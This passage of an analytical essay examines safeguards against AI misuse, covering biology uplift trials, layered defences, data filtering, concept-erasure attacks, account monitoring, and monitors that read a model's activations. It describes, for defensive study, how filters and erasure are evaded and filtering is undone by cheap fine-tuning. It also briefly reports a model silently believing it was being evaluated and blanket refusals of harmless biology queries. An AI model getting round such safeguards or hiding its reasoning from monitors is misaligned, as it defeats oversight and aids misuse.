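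The participants' experience suggests why the chatbots did not help more. For one core task, the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Heavy chatbot users did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots lost some faith in them, while people without chatbots became more convinced that they were missing out.

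The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's success rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The internet group's rate was 6.6%, so the top of that range would put the chatbot group's at about 17%. The results are therefore consistent with a u of more than ten percentage points, ten times the figure in the invented example. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

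Unlike the trial's participants, a real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and join the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker could also spend more than eight weeks on the work and study in the evenings, which the trial's rules did not allow. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Newer models and better-trained users

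The chatbots in the trial are now more than a year old. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning they could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic places the model above the first threshold but below the second. Anthropic judges that the model still has several weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts.

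The CB-1 judgement seems to conflict with the trial, which found no clear benefit for beginners. The newer models are much more capable, which may explain the difference. The judgement may also be a precaution, since a company can apply safeguards without showing that a beginner would succeed.

The decision about CB-2 has become harder. In June, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 described it as much less clear than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic asked teams to work with the model on demanding research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks earlier. Mythos 5.2 also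 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how novel a small change was.

So the model could save trained people weeks of work without giving them a plan that was likely to succeed. This is reassuring only while the model keeps making mistakes that its developer is trying to eliminate. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but doubts that such tests will reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

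Critics also question the threshold itself. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic had narrowed CB-2 from significantly helping threat actors to substituting for scarce experts, which is harder for a model to do. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, asked Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders and to commission independent risk assessments. These requests are reasonable because Anthropic both sells the model and decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

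Possible attackers also include experts. Anthropic (2026) lists biology among seven areas of harm in its report on misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases of research that could have aided weapons development. According to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the users were scientists and Anthropic could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate, but it banned accounts anyway.

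These cases weaken the argument from beginners' ignorance. A trained scientist can recognise a wrong step, ask a better question and try again, much as a Mario fan can reject a bad likeness. Scientists also need less help, so u isn't obviously larger for them, but they are more likely than beginners to benefit from a partial or damaged answer.

### How strict can a provider afford to be?

Companies have mixed feelings about blocking cartoon characters because many paying customers want them. Hardly any want a biological weapon, so a provider can spend more on a weapons classifier and accept more false positives.

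Anthropic accepted a great many false positives when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. According to Constantin, the refusals became a running joke, and some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Even after Anthropic loosened the safeguards in August, one person complained that Fable 5 still would not explain how babies are made. Sora 2's users were just as annoyed when it refused to show them Dracula, but OpenAI had much less reason to put up with their complaints.

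Outside tests suggest that Anthropic's strictness lasted into the autumn. SecureBio, a non-profit, regularly sent ten developers' models a set of 542 expert-written biology prompts for its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts in October and 57% in early November. Some of these prompts are deliberately borderline, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, an image service that refused two in five harmless requests would probably soon lose its customers.

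A stricter filter is harder to evade but also more annoying to use. Anthropic's classifiers have a safety margin, meaning they also block requests that are very likely harmless but closely resemble forbidden ones. An attacker has to disguise a request well enough to get past this margin, and a heavier disguise will often make the answer less useful. An equally wide margin around Mario would block most requests for moustached men in overalls.

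Refusals in biology still hinder legitimate work. Anthropic admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Blocking a question about a toxin might slow down work on a treatment, which is more serious than someone not getting a picture of a cartoon character.

### Cyber misuse falls in between

A security engineer looking for a flaw in her own company's software may type the same request as an intruder looking for a flaw in someone else's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes rules that let Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. This is a sensible place to draw a line, but finding a flaw is already part of an attacker's work.

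Cyber misuse resembles Mario in that an attacker can usually check an answer by running it, and can try again within minutes if it fails. AI agents can also do the work themselves, so the user doesn't need manual skill. Fortune (2025) reported on a large espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which the attackers used Claude to carry out cyberattacks as well as to advise on them. For this kind of misuse, u may be fairly close to 1 once the attacker is past the safeguards.

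Most cyberattacks do limited damage, however, and victims can repair their systems. The effects of blocking too much are also easier to measure than in biology. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding and other computer tasks, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to security. Anthropic said that it had cut false positives for cybersecurity by 60% in that release. Three weeks later, it temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false positives again. Anthropic keeps adjusting the margin in both directions, so it has evidently not found a clean boundary.

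| | Cartoon characters | Cyber misuse | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | One recognisable picture | Code or commands that work against a target | A long, correct procedure that someone manages to carry out |
| Who can verify it | Anyone, at a glance | The attacker, by running it | An expert, or a laboratory after weeks of work |
| How many successes matter | Many, because each does little harm | Usually several, though one can be serious | Possibly one |
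| How sharp the boundary is | Fairly sharp for famous characters | Blurred, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws | Clear for the worst requests, blurred for much of virology and toxicology |
| What over-blocking costs | Lost pictures and annoyed customers | Slower programming and weaker defence | Unanswered health questions and slower medical research |
| Who attacks | Fans, pranksters and some harassers | Criminals, spies and curious amateurs | Probably very few people, some of them trained scientists or working for states |

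### Which lessons carry over?

The failures on cartoon characters show that a filter around a capable model will miss something, and that people who want the forbidden content will look for the gaps. A company should therefore plan for its weapons classifier to fail. It should also judge the classifier by how well it handles new attacks, since a scrambled name was enough to get past Sora 2's filter. The classifier needs to understand requests about as well as the model does, whether they concern biology or video games.

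Failure rates on cartoon characters do not carry over to weapons information. Hoag and colleagues found protected content in more than a quarter of responses to prompts without names, but they were studying fairly cheap filters that companies had limited enthusiasm for building, and a user who got past those filters had nothing left to do. Anthropic's classifiers are much harder to beat, and an attacker who beats them still has to do most of the work of making a weapon. Cyber misuse is closer to the cartoon case because attackers can check their results and retry quickly, so the record of image filters is more worrying for network security than for preventing home-made pathogens.

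The protection from a low u is unlikely to last, though. It depends on models making mistakes that users can't notice or correct, and these should become less common as models improve. If a future chatbot could reliably guide a beginner through every step and correct errors from photographs, getting past the filter would be nearly the whole task, as it is with Mario.

A new version of Hong and colleagues' trial could show how far this has already gone. One group of beginners would have only the internet. The other would also have a current model with its classifiers switched on, and would use a jailbreak known to work against them. Both would do harmless stand-in tasks, as in the original. Suppose the jailbreak group completed the core tasks about twice as often, at roughly the 40% against 19% that the researchers originally planned for. Then neither the damage that evasion does to answers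 nor the difficulty of laboratory work would be giving much protection, and failure on cartoon characters would be a good predictor of failure on weapons information. About 75 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference.

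## What should stand behind the filter?

A provider that expects its filter to miss some misuse needs other kinds of safeguards behind it. It can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example, or monitor accounts over time. In a layered defence like this, misuse has to get past every safeguard to cause harm. All of these safeguards fail sometimes, so a good second layer fails on different requests from the first.

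### Three layers that each miss one in ten

Suppose a defence has three layers and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those attempts get past all three. If the same rewording defeats all three, close to 10% get through, and the second and third layers add almost no protection.

Most real defences are somewhere in between. In a simple model, each layer misses a share m of attempts, and a share s defeats every layer for the same reason. The layers treat all other attempts independently. With k layers,

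share let through = s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) / (1 − s))^k

With m at 10%, this gives:

| Attempts that defeat every layer (s) | Let through by three layers | Let through by four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even if only 1% of attempts use a method that gets past every layer, those attempts make up nearly everything that three layers miss, so a fourth layer of the same kind hardly helps.

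In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, 3.9% of the forbidden pictures got past both the prompt and image layers, which puts s at roughly 1.5%. But the test used a fixed set of pictures. People who can retry will look for requests that defeat every layer and share them, so s is probably higher against a determined group.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the model

A model can't reveal what it never learned. In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A blocklist flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded all of these, 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. In the other version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and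 restored the harmless ones.

Blocklists did poorly at stopping people who asked for Mario, but they work better for filtering training data because hardly anyone writes a virology paper to get it past a filter. The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on one test of biothreat-related knowledge, but about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted learning the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training (fine-tuning) on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

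The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. A second safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt.

Filtering seems to become more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens, so an article about Syria could lose its sentence about a skin disease and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about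 1/30. The model scored around chance on medical exam questions, and one filtered model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Undoing a filter is much cheaper than repeating the training, even when filtering sets a model back by a factor of 7,000. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of undoing a filter for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing time. They estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100.

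That estimate assumes that the attacker already has the right data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues relied on research datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Most of the data for protein models is public, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well as to the models.

Data filtering therefore hinders a beginner fairly well but does little to stop a well-equipped laboratory. It should work better on a commercial service, where users normally can't retrain the model freely. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering a huge dataset is expensive and error-prone, and can reduce the data's quality. The models in these experiments were also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

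### Erasing a concept from a finished image model

Retraining an image model to remove one cartoon character would cost far too much, so researchers have developed concept erasure, which suppresses a concept in a model that is already trained. Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recovered erased concepts from all seven (*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, 2023).

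They left each erased model unchanged and used a few example pictures to search for an embedding that would bring the concept back. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the requested object, averaged over ten objects such as churches and golf balls. The original model scored 77.9%.

| Method | After erasure | With the recovered embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
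| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |

The last two methods steer the model during image generation, and the others change its weights. The researchers also recovered artists' styles, which matters for anyone hoping to replace a blocklist of artists' names with a permanent edit.

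The search might have taught the models something new instead of finding what was already there. To check, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's training. The search worked much worse for the missing digit, so the erased models had probably kept their concepts. They suspect that erasure mostly acts as a filter on inputs. It cuts the link between a name and a picture, but other inputs can still produce the picture.

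Newer methods do better. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) adjusts the prompt's embedding before the model generates an image, and reports strong results even on paraphrases, such as "sleek jetliner" for an aeroplane. *GRACE* (2026) tested the erasure of celebrities, characters and styles, and found that attacks brought back the erased concept in several models, though its own method was among the most resistant.

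The underlying problem remains, though. *VisualErase* (2026) observes that the hardened methods still build their protection around prompts and embeddings, and that other researchers have since recovered erased concepts without using any text. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also notes that many methods leave traces of the concept. Pham and colleagues' attack is still a standard test, and *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) used it on its own method and earlier ones.

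This attack requires the model's weights, so an ordinary customer of a commercial service couldn't use it. Erasure is probably worth using there, along with the rewriting and negative prompts that sharply cut the number of recognisable characters. Erasure is weakest in a downloadable model, where a provider has few other options.

### Watching accounts over time

Watching an account's history can catch a forbidden request that the user has split into harmless pieces. It also limits how often someone can try. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts, independently. A user with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%:

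1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

With ten accounts, the same person gets 50 attempts and the chance rises to 39%. Account penalties therefore work only if new accounts are hard to get. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named illegal resellers as one of the attackers' sources of model access. A reseller sits between the provider and the real users, so fifty users may look to the provider like one busy customer.

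Monitoring can also repeat the filter's mistakes. If a provider reviews only accounts that the filter has flagged several times, it will miss a user who finds a reliable rewording on another model before using it on the provider's. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged accounts in sensitive subjects would help, although staff would spend most of their time on harmless material such as students' homework.

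It is hard to say how well any of this works, because a company can publish the cases it caught, as Anthropic has done, but not the ones it missed.

### Letting vetted professionals past the filter

Most of a biology filter's false positives fall on biologists. A provider can check who they are and give them a more permissive filter, which allows the provider to be stricter with everyone else.

Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1,000 requests a day, and 800 of them come from a few thousand professionals. Once those people have their own route, the filter wrongly stops only 200 requests a day. The provider could then tighten the public filter until that number rose fivefold and still stop no more legitimate requests than before.

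The provider's vetting may mistakenly admit an attacker to the permissive version. If 100 attackers face a public filter that lets 1% of them through, about one should succeed on average. Admitting just one attacker roughly doubles that number. Credentials show that someone is a scientist but are weak evidence of their intentions, and criminals can steal a scientist's account. The permissive version should therefore keep some monitoring and unlock only the subject that each user works on.

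A new way of training could make such divisions more secure than a filter can. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to a language model, one for each sensitive subject. During training, virology papers always update the virology module but update the rest of the model only some of the time. The provider can then switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public. A member of the public who got past the filter would reach a model with much less knowledge of virology.

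The researchers tried this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. The results were close to those from separate models trained on filtered data, and one training run produced five versions that would otherwise have taken five runs. Switched-off abilities also came back more slowly under fine-tuning than abilities the researchers had tried to remove after training. But that test used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the ability.

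Some knowledge also spreads between subjects. In a simpler experiment with children's stories, a model with one topic switched off still did as well on that topic as an ordinary model about 60% of the way through its training. Presumably the other stories had taught it much of the same language. Virology also overlaps with ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for commercial services. The provider would train a model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a database that the model could access only for trusted users. The filtered model's ability to use supplied text, which was a weakness in their experiments, would be useful here.

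### Bug bounties and rapid patches

Attackers keep learning after a filter's release, so the filter has to keep changing. A company can patch weaknesses it finds through a bug bounty or other means. Anthropic's replacement classifier for Fable 5, for example, was a patch against a known jailbreak.

Anthropic has also automated part of the search. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find at least as much as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but the result matters if it holds up, because an automated system can attack each new patch as soon as the patch is ready.

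Two separate searches also allow a rough estimate of what both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one search finds a weaknesses, the other finds b, and c are on both lists, then

estimated total = a × b / c

If the bounty found 20 weaknesses, the automated system found 15, and 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and the company would know of 30. The true total would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the easy weaknesses first.

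Patching can't take back an answer that somebody already has, so patches are better at stopping a technique from spreading than at stopping the first person who finds it. A week's delay hardly matters if the answer is a picture of Mario, but even one day may be too long if it is a weapons procedure.

### Monitors inside the model

A monitor that reads the model's internal activity works from the model's interpretation of a request. If Sora 2's generator associated "crossing aminal" with Animal Crossing, a monitor attached to it could have looked for that association.

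The linear probes in Anthropic's weapons classifiers are the simplest monitors of this kind. But a probe detects only what its training examples covered, and it can't help when each question is harmless on its own.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One language model describes the activations in writing, and a second tries to rebuild them from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

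A probe scores one known danger, whereas these descriptions could alert a reviewer to something nobody had thought to look for. But the descriptions can be wrong, because training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly check whether the text is true. Running two more language models on every conversation would also be expensive, so a provider would probably save them for suspicious cases.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs monitors based on tools of this sort, but that its interpretability team doesn't think they are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. The team is mostly concerned with misbehaviour by the model itself, such as covering up a disallowed action, and less with users who ask for forbidden things. It considers the work urgent because newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without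 writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an ordinary monitor to read.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious. It says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

### Checks outside the AI system

Someone who wants to build a virus needs materials as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, have an expert review any match, and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this.

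The check doesn't depend on which chatbot the customer used or how they worded the prompt. It lowers the chance that someone who got a useful answer from the chatbot can finish the weapon, and it works equally well against someone who learned everything from textbooks.

Screening has gaps. A supplier that doesn't screen its orders offers no protection. Comparing orders against a database is also a kind of blocklist, so it is most reliable for sequences close to those already listed. Screening doesn't address chemical weapons, for which the nearest equivalent is controlling the sale of ingredients.

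Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, because the attacker needs only a computer. The defence outside AI is to fix the systems under attack. According to Martin, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks were new. The victims could in principle have fixed them beforehand.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers depend on a provider running the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, users can run it on their own machines and delete any external filter. Nobody can close their accounts or check their credentials, and a patch doesn't reach copies already downloaded.

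The NCSC reported in November 2026 that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access, both of which get round the provider's controls. But the agency added that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would not already have had. They mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

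Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is one of two kinds of protection that still work after a model is downloaded, because the downloaded copy lacks that information too. Filtering therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, even though an attacker can try to reverse it and may succeed for less than $100. It also has to be widespread, since an attacker needs only one capable model whose developer didn't filter the data.

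The other is a control outside AI, such as DNA screening, which a user can't switch off by editing a file. The case for it strengthens as open models improve. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones in 2025. If they are still about that far behind, a perfect filter on the best commercial model would keep a dangerous ability out of general reach for only about a year, unless open developers left the knowledge out of their models. Governments and DNA suppliers could use that year to close the gaps in screening.

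### Which layers fail together?

Layers that depend on the same information tend to fail on the same requests.

| Pair of layers | Likely to fail together? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist and concept erasure | Often | Both can depend on the words people normally use for the concept |
| Prompt classifier and the model's trained refusal | Often | Both judge the request, so a convincing disguise can fool both |
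| Filter and account review based on its flags | Often | A request that raises no flag leaves nothing to review |
| Vetting and account monitoring | Sometimes | A real scientist with bad intentions has a good explanation for both |
| Prompt classifier and output classifier | Sometimes | The output shows what the disguise concealed, unless the output is disguised too |
| Separate classifier and internal probe | Less often | They work from different information, though they may share training examples |
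| Any chatbot filter and DNA screening | Rarely | Rewording a prompt has no effect on an order for DNA |

These are judgements, since hardly anyone has measured such correlations. Even the last pair isn't fully independent, because a trained virologist is more likely than a beginner to get past both.

The choice of the next layer can matter more than the number of layers. If two filters each miss 10% of attempts, including the same 5% because of a shared weakness, together they miss about 5.3%. A third filter with the same weakness would reduce that only to 5.0%, while an unrelated check with the same 10% miss rate would reduce it to about 0.5%.

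### Objections

Account monitoring means a company stores what people type, including their medical worries, and sometimes reads it. A provider can keep only flagged conversations and limit human review to a few severe harms. But to recognise a project spread over several weeks, it has to keep several weeks of harmless-looking messages. That intrusion seems justified for preventing biological weapons but far out of proportion for protecting a copyrighted character such as Mario.

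Cost is less of a problem than it used to be. O'Brien and colleagues' data filter used under 1% of the training computation, and probes add very little to the cost of running a model. Vetting and human review remain expensive because they require skilled people, and small developers may not be able to afford them. Companies could spread the cost of vetting by sharing a service.

Vetting also favours people with a university address. A graduate student at a little-known institution may do the same work as somebody at Harvard and wait much longer for approval, or never get it. Sponsorship by a supervisor and a proper appeals process would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The realistic alternative is often worse, however. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards would have refused both researchers.

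The loss of useful knowledge is harder to answer. A blocklist that discards one document in twelve surely removes a lot of ordinary biology, including some that vaccine researchers need. Removable modules could eventually keep the knowledge for people who need it. So far Roland and colleagues have tested them on models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Until the modules work in models that large, a company that wants its best model to help vaccine researchers will probably have to leave the virology in the model and depend on its filter, with account monitoring and DNA screening behind it.
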